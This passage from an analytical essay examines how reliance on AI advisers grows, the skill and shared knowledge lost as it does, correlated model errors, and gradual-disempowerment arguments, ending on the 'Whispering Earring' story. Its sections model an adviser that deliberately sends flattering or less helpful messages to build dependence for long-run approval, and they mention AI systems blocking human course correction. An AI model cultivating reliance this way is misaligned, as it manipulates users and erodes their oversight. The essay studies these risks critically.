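The model runs in rounds, in each of which the adviser sends a message and the person acts. The *influence coefficient*, ε, is the fraction of the person's behaviour that currently follows the advice. If ε is 0.3, Ruth does what the assistant recommends 30 percent of the time and what she would have done anyway the other 70 percent. From one round to the next, ε changes as follows:

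ε(t+1) = (1 − δ) × ε(t) + η × (1 − ε(t))

Here δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly a message builds new reliance. Since η applies only to behaviour that doesn't follow the advice yet, growth slows as ε rises. Suppose that Ruth starts at zero, with η = 0.01 and δ = 0.002:

| Rounds | 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

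Reliance stops growing at ε = η / (η + δ), where each round adds as much reliance as fades. This limit depends only on the ratio of η to δ, and it is 1 only if reliance never fades. If the assistant stopped building reliance after 100 rounds, Ruth's reliance would take about 350 more rounds to fall by half.

Oberman leaves the quality of the advice out of this formula so that his results hold however good or bad the advice is. In his model, an engaging or flattering message can build reliance even if the advice is poor, whereas in the chain, people rely on an assistant because its advice is slightly better than their own judgment.

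### Power as what a person can guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the value she can guarantee herself whatever the adviser says. In his simplest example, she chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy task worth 0. Without the adviser, she always chooses the hard task. If ε is 0.3, an adviser that always recommended the easy task would divert her 30 percent of the time, so she can guarantee herself an average of only 0.7 per round.

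More influence cannot raise this guarantee, because an adviser with more influence can imitate one with less. Suppose Ruth follows the assistant on 80 decisions out of 100. On 30 of those, it could recommend what she was going to do anyway, which would give it the same effect as an assistant she follows on 50. It can therefore do any harm that the less influential assistant could, so the worst case at 80 is at least as bad as at 50.

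This argument assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone. That seems realistic for a chatbot, which can produce almost any text. It also assumes that Ruth makes no use of advice she doesn't follow. In reality, she might see what is wrong with a bad recommendation and come up with a better plan. Oberman shows that such a person still can't guarantee herself more than she could without an adviser, and that she has no advantage left at ε = 1. He doesn't know whether her guarantee falls steadily in between.

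A kind adviser lowers the guarantee just as much as a hostile one. If the assistant always recommended the task Ruth valued, she would lose nothing in practice, and Oberman's overall measure of loss counts that in the assistant's favor. But she would still be unable to resist if the assistant changed. Counting this as lost power is a value judgment, and it follows a tradition in political philosophy that regards people as unfree if they depend on someone else's goodwill.

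### When building reliance pays

Suppose the adviser receives approval each round and tries to maximize its total over time. It can either give its most helpful answer or send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The reliance-building message lowers immediate approval by *c* but raises ε. Oberman assumes that people who defer more also second-guess less and give higher ratings, so each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round.

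Later approval counts for less than approval now. The *discount factor*, γ, is the value of approval one round later as a fraction of its value now. At γ = 0.95, approval 14 rounds away counts for about half as much as approval now.

Starting from zero, one message that builds reliance raises ε by η. This brings in αη in the next round, and then a little less each round as the reliance fades. Building reliance pays if the discounted total exceeds the cost:

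αη × (γ + γ²(1 − δ) + γ³(1 − δ)² + …) > *c*

The sum in brackets equals γ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)), so the condition becomes

γ > *c* / (αη + *c*(1 − δ))

An adviser less patient than this threshold never builds reliance. In Oberman's worked example, α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, which puts the threshold at about 0.91. At γ = 0.95, building reliance pays if the relationship lasts long enough:

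| Length of session | Cost of one message | Later approval gained |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.100 | 0.097 |
| 16 rounds | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| No end | 0.100 | 0.190 |

The adviser's best strategy is therefore to build reliance only in sessions of at least 16 rounds. That threshold is not the point at which building reliance becomes dangerous. In a 16-round session, the adviser would send only one such message, at the start, and ε would rise from 0 to 0.01. In an endless relationship, it would send them for 64 rounds and stop when ε reached about 0.47, because each message adds less reliance than the one before and eventually the adviser would lose more than it gained by sending another. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would continue for 229 rounds and ε would reach 0.90. Oberman concludes that the length of the relationship and the assistant's memory can matter as much for safety as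 the assistant's disposition.

### What caps and resets can do

Oberman considers two safeguards. A *cap* keeps ε below a fixed level no matter how the conversation goes. A *reset* returns ε to a starting level after a set number of rounds, for instance by wiping the assistant's memory.

A cap limits how much of her guarantee Ruth can lose from her present position, but it doesn't undo what has already happened. Suppose Ruth has a 10 percent chance of following the assistant's advice each day, the most the cap allows, and the assistant recommends evicting the same family every day. After 20 days, the chance that the family still has its home is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. A cap can also leave the adviser a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

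The limit Oberman proves for caps is also weak over long periods, because a single bad decision can affect everything after it. At γ = 0.95, a 5 percent cap doesn't rule out losing everything. In his simplest example, where one choice has no effect on the next, the loss is only proportional to ε, and a 5 percent cap limits it to 5 percent.

A reset can remove the assistant's reason to build reliance, and in the example, ending every session after 15 rounds is enough to do so. But a reset doesn't limit how much the assistant can influence Ruth. If she begins each session already following 60 percent of the advice, an assistant that built reliance anyway could bring her to about 65 percent by the end. Ruth also still remembers earlier sessions after the assistant's memory is wiped, so resets help only if her reliance falls between sessions.

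Oberman also proves that no one-time check on influence at deployment can usefully limit the later loss, because the conversations that follow change the level of influence the check measured.

### Adding the loss of skill

Oberman always compares Ruth with what she could do alone on the day she started. He acknowledges that this ability declines with disuse, but leaves the decline out of his model. The following equation adds this decline in a simple form, as an illustration that is not part of his paper.

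Let Ruth's skill, *s*, run from 0 to 1. She practises only on the decisions she makes herself, a share of 1 − ε. Practice closes a fraction *g* of the gap between her skill and 1, and she forgets a fraction *d* of her skill each round. Her skill settles where the two balance:

*s* = *g*(1 − ε) / (*g*(1 − ε) + *d*)

With *g* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.01:

| ε | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
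| Skill | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Ruth's skill falls by 12 points as she hands over the first half of her decisions, and by another 30 as the share she hands over rises from 80 to 95 percent. Someone who judged the danger by the early stages would underestimate it.

If skill is the share of decisions she gets right, and the assistant gets 85 percent right, then at ε = 0.8 the overall share is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 78 percent. This is less than the 83 percent she managed alone, although the assistant is better than she ever was. She could reach 85 percent by following it every time, but that would leave her with no skill. If the assistant were right 95 percent of the time, the overall share at ε = 0.8 would be 86 percent, which is more than she managed alone.

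*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) also treats skill and results separately. In its model, more AI assistance always lowers people's long-run skill, but productivity falls only if skill decays fast enough. The loss of skill follows from the assumption that AI help and human effort are perfect substitutes. The model therefore doesn't cover people who use help with one part of a task to work harder on another.

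The illustration also lacks the last link of the chain, in which lower skill increases reliance. Huang and Vishnoi (2026) include this link in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. In their model, people delegate more when the AI performs better than they do and less when it performs worse. If the share they delegate stays fixed, their skill settles at a single level, much as in the illustration. But if the share responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. Either people practise until they no longer need the AI, or they delegate everything and lose the skill.

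A small difference in how much a person delegates at the start can decide which of these happens. With the settings Huang and Vishnoi use for their main graphs, the AI has a skill of 0.5. A person with the same skill becomes independent if she starts by delegating less than a third of her tasks, and dependent if she starts by delegating more. If the AI's skill is 0.8 and hers is still 0.5, the threshold drops to 11 percent or lower. This is the self-reinforcing loop of the chain, but it also works in reverse, because a person who gets better has less reason to delegate.

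The model's other main result is that a person who starts out worse than the AI gains from it at first, but eventually does worse than she would have without it. This depends on assuming that practice alone eventually brings everyone to perfect performance, which is above the level of any AI. The result might not hold if Ruth could never get more than 83 percent right, however long she practised, and the assistant got 95 percent right.

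An employer may have a reason to prevent the decline. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that can leave a task to AI or keep a less capable worker involved. Keeping her involved slows the work now but makes her more skilled later. She learns from working with the AI and from taking over when it can't do the job. She has little to learn from if the AI never works, and she gets little practice at working alone if it never fails.

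### Economic models of shared knowledge

Ruth's practice can also benefit other people. While sorting out one tenant's arrears, she might discover that the benefit office has changed a rule, and tell her colleagues. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a model around this kind of by-product. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. People who work to understand their own case produce some of both, but they consider only the benefit to themselves.

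Accurate personal advice makes the effort of learning less worthwhile, so people learn less and add less to shared knowledge. Decisions improve at first, but general knowledge goes out of date and fewer people renew it. Losing that knowledge also makes it less rewarding to learn about one's own case, because the details of a tenant's income are of little use to somebody who doesn't know the rules.

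Whether knowledge can collapse completely depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when the reward for it changes by 1 percent. The critical value is 4. Suppose shared knowledge is already very low and falls to a tenth of that level. Maintaining it then takes only a hundredth as much effort. If the elasticity is 2, people's effort falls to a tenth, which is more than enough, and knowledge recovers. If it is 6, their effort falls to a thousandth and knowledge keeps shrinking.

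With an elasticity below 4, better advice still reduces shared knowledge, but the community doesn't get trapped at zero. Above 4, shared knowledge collapses to zero if it starts too low, and once the advice passes a certain accuracy, shared knowledge collapses from any starting level.

People's long-run welfare therefore rises with the accuracy of the advice up to a point and then falls. The paper's formulas imply that if people share knowledge very effectively and the elasticity is above 4, the best level of accuracy is more than 80 percent of the way to the threshold for certain collapse. Most improvements on the way to that threshold would have been good for people, so experience would give them little warning.

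Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting the accuracy of personal AI advice. If shared knowledge has fallen too far, they suggest first withholding the advice until that knowledge recovers. Their limit makes the advice less accurate, whereas Oberman's cap restricts how much people follow it. In the model, better sharing of what people learn raises welfare and makes collapse less likely without making the advice worse.

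The model is purely theoretical, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises several of its foundations. Nobody has measured the elasticity that determines whether the model predicts decline or collapse. A value of 4 would mean a strong response, with people cutting their effort by about a third when its reward falls by 10 percent. The critique also disputes the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge, points to a long history of similar alarms, and calls the proposed limits politically infeasible. It cites a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline fits the claim that people contribute less when they can ask an AI, but it doesn't show that programmers as a whole know less.

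Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the objection about AI-generated knowledge. They accept that AI can make discoveries where a computer can check the result, as with formal proofs. When they add a fixed amount of such knowledge to the model, shared knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. If AI could fully replace human discovery, their conclusion would not follow.

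Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in each generation of the model are identical and disappear before the next generation arrives. In a real housing office, Ruth and Sam work side by side, and she can teach him things he would not have made the effort to learn. Robbins argues that adding older people who pass on knowledge would change the results about collapse. Such teaching would probably slow the decline, but if Sam learns less than Ruth did, he has less to teach whoever comes after him.

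Other models suggest that it matters what people do when copying an AI fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Collins and colleagues on *Rogers' paradox*. Copying takes little effort, but it may not make a population better off on average, because fewer people learn anything new. Copying an AI leads to the same problem unless people learn for themselves after a copied answer fails. The paper also describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which people can end up worse off than before they had AI.

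The AI's design may also matter. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing several specialised systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, with a single global one worsens learning in at least one respect.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Oberman calls his single number for reliance a caricature, and it can mislead. Suppose Ruth sends 95 routine letters as the assistant wrote them and decides five evictions without its help. Her ε is 0.95, but she has kept the decisions that matter most. If she wrote the letters herself and let the assistant decide the evictions, her ε would be 0.05. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews evidence that reliance also differs between people and changes with what they see the AI get right or wrong. A formula with the same η for everybody leaves all of this out.

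People can also learn from advice. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a study by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they used feedback from an AI. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) assumes that people learn something when AI helps them, but much less than when they work alone. In the illustration above, if Ruth learned a fifth as much from a decision she handed over as from one she made herself, her skill at ε = 0.8 would settle at 0.64 instead of 0.50. If she learned equally from both, her skill would not fall at all. When Huang and Vishnoi tried a similar change, the outcome with heavy delegation and low skill remained, though people kept some of their skill.

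The assumption that the adviser plans ahead for approval is harder to assess. Nobody has shown that current assistants do this, and a system trained only on ratings of single replies would have no reason to lose approval now to gain more later. But an adviser may not need to plan ahead to build reliance. Oberman assumes that building reliance lowers immediate approval, whereas participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies higher. If such replies also build reliance, *c* is zero or negative and the threshold disappears. Short sessions would then no longer remove the incentive, because the message would not lower approval even at first.

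Researchers have not measured the model's parameters for everyday use of an assistant. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), studies mostly measure reliance in one-off interactions. The closest figures come from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), in which people discussed with an AI whether claims were true. They agreed with it in 20.9 percent of cases at the start and 28.5 percent after four weeks, while the study's measure of independent thinking did not change. People can agree with an AI in conversation without acting on its advice, and the participants may have agreed more because the AI was right.

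Even if agreement measured ε perfectly, these two figures would not be enough to predict where reliance is heading. They fit η = 0.025 per week with no fading, with ε reaching 0.59 after six months and continuing to rise towards 1. They fit η = 0.109 and δ = 0.254 equally well, with ε levelling off at 0.30. A three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) looks more like the second case, because early on, flattering AI made people more inclined to ask it for advice, and the effect then persisted.

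Huang and Vishnoi describe how researchers could estimate their model's parameters, though so far they have tried the method only on artificial data. To apply it to Ruth, researchers would record how many decisions she hands to the assistant each week and have her decide some randomly chosen files without it. After enough weeks, they could tell whether she hands over more decisions when her unaided ones get worse, and whether her reliance is levelling off.

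## From individual dependence to collective loss of control

Suppose researchers did follow Ruth for years and found that her reliance kept climbing. That would be bad for her and perhaps for her tenants, but a country could have many people like her and still govern itself. Several more things have to be true before her situation becomes a danger to society:

1. Reliance like hers becomes common, including among people who make laws, set standards and do research.
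2. Different AI assistants share many leans and errors, so their effects add up instead of cancelling out.
3. Companies, governments and other institutions come to need human judgment less.
4. People lose the skill to notice that something is going wrong, or the standing to do anything about it.
5. By the time enough people want to change course, the loss is hard to reverse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on risks from general-purpose AI, describes how individual losses of autonomy could build up across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. But it calls this "highly speculative" and says researchers have no methods for detecting or measuring such effects. Its evidence about individuals is also limited. It cites the Polish colonoscopy study for the loss of skill, and a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI scored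 lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. But people who think less critically may use AI more.

AI use is widespread. Figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply that ChatGPT alone has about 700 million weekly users, but they don't measure how many of those people follow its advice, or on what subjects.

### Why institutions respond to people

The best-known theory of this kind is *gradual disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in January 2025. They argue that economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly responsive to people partly because they depend on people. If AI systems can do what people do for these institutions, that dependence ends, and people can lose their influence without anyone seizing power.

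*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay otherwise critical of the theory, accepts its argument that a culture that leaves its members unable to work or feed themselves could survive and spread once machines do the work. Until now, such a culture could not last.

Some parts of the theory depend on AI replacing people's labour, and others on people taking its advice or coming to share its views:

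| | Replaced labour | Advice and persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Firms need fewer workers, so people have less to bargain with | Managers and investors let AI decide what to make and buy |
| **Culture** | AI produces more of what people read, watch and hear | Conversations with AI change what people value |
| **State** | Governments depend less on citizens' work | Politicians and officials ask AI what the law should be |

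Either kind of change could happen without the other. For example, politicians could keep their seats and votes while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain what existing laws mean.

Sharma and colleagues describe how the two could combine. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working without AI, even if the teams' output reflects values that people would not have expressed on their own. Suppose housing offices that use an AI assistant can manage twice as many flats and win most of the contracts. If the assistant is slightly stricter about rent arrears than housing officers used to be, most tenants will end up under a stricter policy that no officer chose.

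The argument about labour has a gap, because people could lose their wages and still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and if AI systems do earn something, governments can tax it. Power would then probably be concentrated in a few people rather than lost by humanity as a whole. This reply depends on governments continuing to protect property and share out tax revenue after they stop needing most citizens, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Still, it seems right that replacing workers cannot explain how the owners would lose control. They would also have to hand over their decisions, so the theory requires AI advice and persuasion to influence the most powerful people too.

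People can hold formal power without being able to use it. British laws still need the king's assent, for example, though he has no real say in what they contain. But English kings lost their power partly through events that nobody could have missed, when Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later drove out James II, and not merely by listening to advisers.

### A small lean that reaches millions

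Suppose a million people vote on a rent cap and would have split evenly. All of them consult an assistant that raises each voter's probability of voting yes from 50 to 51 percent. The change is far too small for any voter to notice, but it moves the expected result from a tie to a yes win, 510,000 votes to 490,000.

If each voter had a different adviser, and the advisers leaned equally far but in random directions, their leans would nearly cancel out. They would typically change the number of yes votes by about 10, compared with 10,000 for the shared lean. Even if only three voters in ten took the shared advice, it would add 3,000 yes votes and give the yes side a lead of 6,000. The lean would not change the result if 60 percent of voters already supported the cap, so a small lean is dangerous mainly when opinion is closely divided.

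The effect is weaker in small groups, but their decisions can last a long time. Suppose nine committee members are choosing between two technical standards, and each is equally likely to prefer either. If an assistant raises each member's chance of choosing one standard to 55 percent, its chance of winning a majority rises from 50 to 62 percent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over railway track width. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. These cases show how one decision can bind an industry for generations, although at least the British one followed an open political fight.

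AI agents that favour the same methods could also make research look more certain than it is. In Anthropic's trial, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 percent of the time. At that rate, if twenty teams studied the same question with agents that all favoured one method, about 17 would use it, and readers would see something close to a consensus. Without the agents, the teams might have split ten to ten, and readers would have seen that the answer depended on the method.

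Flattery works against this effect. An assistant that tells a landlord he is right and his tenant that she is right may make their quarrel worse, but it doesn't push them both to vote the same way.

### How alike the models are

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions from the website Metaculus, all of which had since resolved. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

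A standard formula shows what this means for somebody who asks several advisers and averages their answers. If *n* advisers are equally good and their errors correlate at *r*, together they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent advisers. At *r* = 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 1.3. At *r* = 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 and a hundred are worth 4.8.

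The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models share mistakes of judgment. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who nearly agreed on every question would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if nobody could have predicted the events any better. The models also saw only the question and a background description, so they may all have lacked the same news. But the three models, which are now well out of date, did share a clear bias towards "yes", overestimating its probability by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

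*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and finds substantial agreement. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a direct link between the models. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. If that is still true, people will find fewer errors in the advice they get as models improve, but asking a second model will be less effective at catching those that remain.

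Models with nothing else in common can still give the same wrong answer if the question makes that answer tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates how often two models would agree by chance, using their error rates and how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. It then compares this baseline with how often the two models give the same wrong answer.

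All of these tests use questions with right answers. Companies can deliberately make their assistants differ on political questions. Jedlička notes that Elon Musk promoted the chatbot Grok as "anti-woke" and that some Chinese models refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects. Assistants might therefore share factual errors and still give quite different political advice.

It is less clear whether people pick up the models' errors. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but he could explain this by their movement towards the truth, and he found no significant further influence from the models (*p* = 0.36). The study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from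 before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, which was too soon for many people to have become reliant on a chatbot. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

### When every check uses the same adviser

Shared errors do the most damage where one person is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose Ruth wrongly refuses a tenant a repayment plan. She might catch the mistake herself, or her manager might on review, or a tribunal might on appeal. If each independently misses 30 percent of such mistakes, all three miss fewer than 3 in 100. If they all ask AI assistants with the same blind spots, a mistake that gets past one gets past the others, and all three miss 30 in 100.

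*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar point about humanity as a whole. Humanity has no central authority or explicit goals, so control at that scale means being able to set goals collectively and change them later. According to the paper, humanity has been resilient because its many parts fail in different ways. People can erode that variety through small delegations to AI, even though each one is often sensible.

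Replacing the people who check AI systems would remove their chance to notice problems. Employers have some reason to replace them, since reviews take time and competitors may be faster. But keeping reviewers isn't enough if they stop trying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if corrections took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The report also mentions researchers' concern that people with weaker judgment will be worse at overseeing AI systems in critical sectors. If so, institutions would lose the ability to check AI systems while coming to depend on them more.

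### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička's main objection to scenarios of gradual disempowerment is that people in them do so little. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but none that slows it down. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI during its 2023 strike. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

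These protests were mainly about jobs and pay, which people can see themselves losing, so they are better evidence against the part of the theory that depends on replaced labour. Ruth still has her wages and likes the help, so she has nothing obvious to protest about. Resistance may also fail. Jedlička himself notes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and he expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI could form a bloc to defend it. The two sides might then fight for a long time without people regaining control.

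In a more radical reply, *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people might not notice a loss of cultural influence at all, because they judge culture by preferences they got from it. If AI gradually changed those preferences, people would feel that they wanted different things, not that they had lost something. Voters and consumers would then have no complaint to act on.

This could happen, but a lack of complaints would not be evidence of capture. People would also not complain if AI had left their preferences alone, or had changed them in ways they would endorse on reflection. People have also often criticised the culture that formed them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests one way this might continue. People exploited by AI products would visibly do badly, while those who chose products that were good for them would do well, and others would copy them. That works for harms people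 can see, such as addiction, but less well for Ruth, who appears to be doing better than ever.

### Experts, rivals and honest warnings

Societies already depend on people deferring to experts. Hardly anyone can check the design of a bridge or the results of a vaccine trial, and most people don't regard this as a loss of control. AI advice is different partly because it comes from so few sources. Engineers train at different universities, argue with one another in public and drive over the bridges themselves, whereas a handful of AI systems could be advising people in every profession at once.

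But human experts also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Spiro compared errors across five subject areas and found that the pattern of human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT closely resembled the models' (*r* = 0.87). He concludes that the models probably learned existing human biases from their training data, but five areas are too few to establish this. If he is right, replacing human advisers with AI would remove less variety than it seems, though it could still strengthen errors that most people already make.

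Competition between AI companies helps only if their products give different advice and people consult more than one. Ruth uses only the assistant her employer bought, so she never finds out whether a rival product would have advised her differently.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic about aligned AI systems, which do what people intend. It argues that heads of government and of AI companies could ask such a system whether they were about to lose control, and it would tell them. They could then agree to stop, since there would probably be only a few dozen of them. The essay also predicts that millions of AI systems will work on remaining alignment problems at more than 100 times human speed. For these reasons, its guess is that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite good alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe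 from misalignment. The essay describes itself as "very rough", and the figure does not come from a model.

This objection weakens the claim that *everyone* would lose control, but if only the few dozen still had influence, almost all of humanity would be disempowered. Much also depends on whose intentions the AI follows. If Ruth's assistant serves her employer, it may not tell tenants how to overturn the employer's policy.

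People can also ignore a clear warning. Scientists have warned about climate change for decades, yet governments have done less than most of those scientists recommend. In a section that gives the opposing case, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how the same might happen with AI. In this scenario, companies and people gain an advantage by handing more decisions to AI, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Most then prefer assistants that play down the risk and treat warnings from anyone else's assistant as an attack. The essay describes this case as more convincing than its writer had expected. The scenario still requires AI systems that are not fully honest, or people who choose not to listen.

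### Whether the loss would be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues describe the final loss as global and permanent, but it could be reversible over a long time. Suppose a country has 10,000 experienced housing officers, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and nobody replaces them. After 20 years, about 1,200 are left. If every officer then trains two people every five years, there are about 3,600 officers after five years and more than 10,000 after ten, ignoring those who leave in the meantime. If the country waited until the last officer had gone, people would have to relearn the job from records and by trial and error.

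Other obstacles may matter more than lost skill. Jedlička describes how money already spent, established routines and the need to coordinate with others can all keep people from abandoning a technology, even if a better one exists. A hospital that has organised its staff, buildings and records around AI could not simply turn it off while doctors retrained. These obstacles can make change slow and expensive, but the loss would be permanent only if something kept people from ever making the change. The people who benefit from the arrangement might have enough power to block it, or the AI systems might block it themselves, as Christiano feared.

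The loss would also have to happen everywhere. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. A country that had kept its own experts could help others to rebuild, and would show them that it was possible. Rivals that adopted AI faster might outcompete that country or force it to follow them, but anyone who predicts global disempowerment has to explain why this would happen in every case.

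### From poorer decisions to extinction

Poorer collective decisions are the easiest outcome to argue for. The argument requires that many people rely on assistants with similar faults and that the usual checks miss some of the resulting errors. The evidence makes both conditions plausible, but nobody has shown that institutions using AI make worse decisions overall than they would without it. They may well make better decisions on most questions and worse ones on a few where the assistants share a mistake. As long as people can discover those mistakes and change course, governments already deal with this kind of problem.

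The argument for a lasting loss of collective control depends on all five premises, and the loss could occur even if the decisions were good. Defenders of the argument also have to explain how the people at the top would lose influence along with everyone else, and why no group or country could restore control. No current study measures either. Evidence that Ruth relies on AI advice or is losing skill would support the early premises without making the later ones much more likely. Someone making the weaker claim that most people lose influence to a small group with powerful AI doesn't have to explain how that group loses control too.

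People can lose power and still be alive, so the claim that they would go extinct needs a further argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* points out that populations live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. The argument therefore has to show why attempts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that extinction could happen because people need a large amount of resources to live well, and a civilization they no longer controlled might use those resources for something else.

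That is possible, but the reason for taking the resources would have to be strong enough to overcome any remaining human wealth, laws and political power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks for concrete examples, such as an incentive to stop producing food, and doubts that the pressure would be strong enough if AI systems were aligned. Dependence on advice could make people slower to notice that farmland was disappearing, or less able to grow food without help, but it would not explain why the land was being put to another use.

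## Is it a loss if the advice is good?

Most of the harms described so far require something to go wrong, such as an outage, an error that nobody catches or a company that rewards flattery. Suppose none of this happens to Ruth. Her assistant always works, its advice is always a little better than her own judgment, it serves only her, and she is content. No experiment can settle whether she has lost something, because people who agree on all these facts can disagree about what makes a life go well.

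### "The Whispering Earring"

In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagined an adviser of this kind. A topaz earring whispers advice to its wearer, always in the form "Better for you if you..." The advice isn't perfect, but it is always better than what she would have come up with on her own, and it aims only at her happiness. If she would be happiest doing her job badly and going home to bed, the earring recommends that. In the story's records of 274 wearers, no one regrets following the advice, and everyone who disobeys it regrets doing so.

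The earring begins by advising on major decisions. As it gets to know the wearer, it moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts, and then to hisses and clicks that each stand for a single muscle movement, which she comes to obey as automatically as people jump at a loud noise. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family. But the priests who prepare dead wearers for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with reasoning and language, has wasted away, while the parts that handle reflexes have grown far too large.

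A visiting sage also learns that the earring's first advice to every wearer is "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this advice, the earring never repeats it. The sage wears the earring for two hours, asks it questions, then takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest part of the treasure vaults.

The usual reading is that someone who hands over every decision, even to a benevolent adviser, ends up as a puppet with an enviable life. The records oddly support this, because everyone who kept the earring on had disobeyed its first piece of advice. If disobeying it always led to regret, all those successful people must have regretted keeping it.

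The story is easier to dismiss because the earring wastes the wearer's brain. One reader commented under the original post that this made the earring "trivially avoidable", since nobody would put on something that destroys the brain. Ruth's brain will be fine, so her case is harder to judge.

### Whether the wearer is still there

*Contra The Usual Interpretation Of The Whispering Earring*, a 2026 essay, asks where the wearer's thinking happens once her neocortex has gone. If she still knows her friends and pursues her own projects, only the earring could be storing her memories and doing her reasoning. The essay suggests that her mind has gradually moved into it, leaving her alive with a very good prosthesis. It appeals to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the links of memory, intention and character between a person at different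 times. On this reading, the earring's first advice is a kind of informed consent, given because many people would regard the process as death. The warning also suggests that the earring isn't malicious, since a malicious device could have lied.

One difficulty is that the earring makes different, better decisions than the wearer would have made. To do that it needs a detailed model of her, but a model of someone isn't necessarily that person. Ruth's mother might know exactly which job would make Ruth happy without being Ruth. We learn from the story that wearers' lives go well, but not that they keep their characters. If a different character would make the wearer happier, the earring has a reason to replace hers.

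The essay compares the earring to the stimulants the writer takes for ADHD, which help him do what he already wanted. This is a good answer when the earring only removes obstacles to the wearer's existing aims, but it doesn't cover changes she never wanted. The comparison is also weaker because the writer can stop taking the stimulants.

Another difficulty is that nobody could check whether the wearer had survived. A commenter on the essay argues that the earring could hold only an approximation of the wearer, and that checking how close it was would generally take an impossible amount of computation. A second commenter disputes the mathematics, arguing that small differences needn't change who somebody is. But even without the mathematics, nobody could tell from the records whether the wearer had survived or been replaced, because a perfect imitation would show no regret either.

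Some readers thought survival didn't matter. One commented on the original story that it makes no difference who is living a rich and happy life, as long as somebody is. Scott Alexander replied by asking whether she would swallow a worm that would eat her brain, take over her goals and live the same life, only better. Anyone who would refuse cares about more than whether somebody lives that life. But the question doesn't help with Ruth, who plainly survives but could still have lost something by no longer deciding much.

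### If only well-being counts

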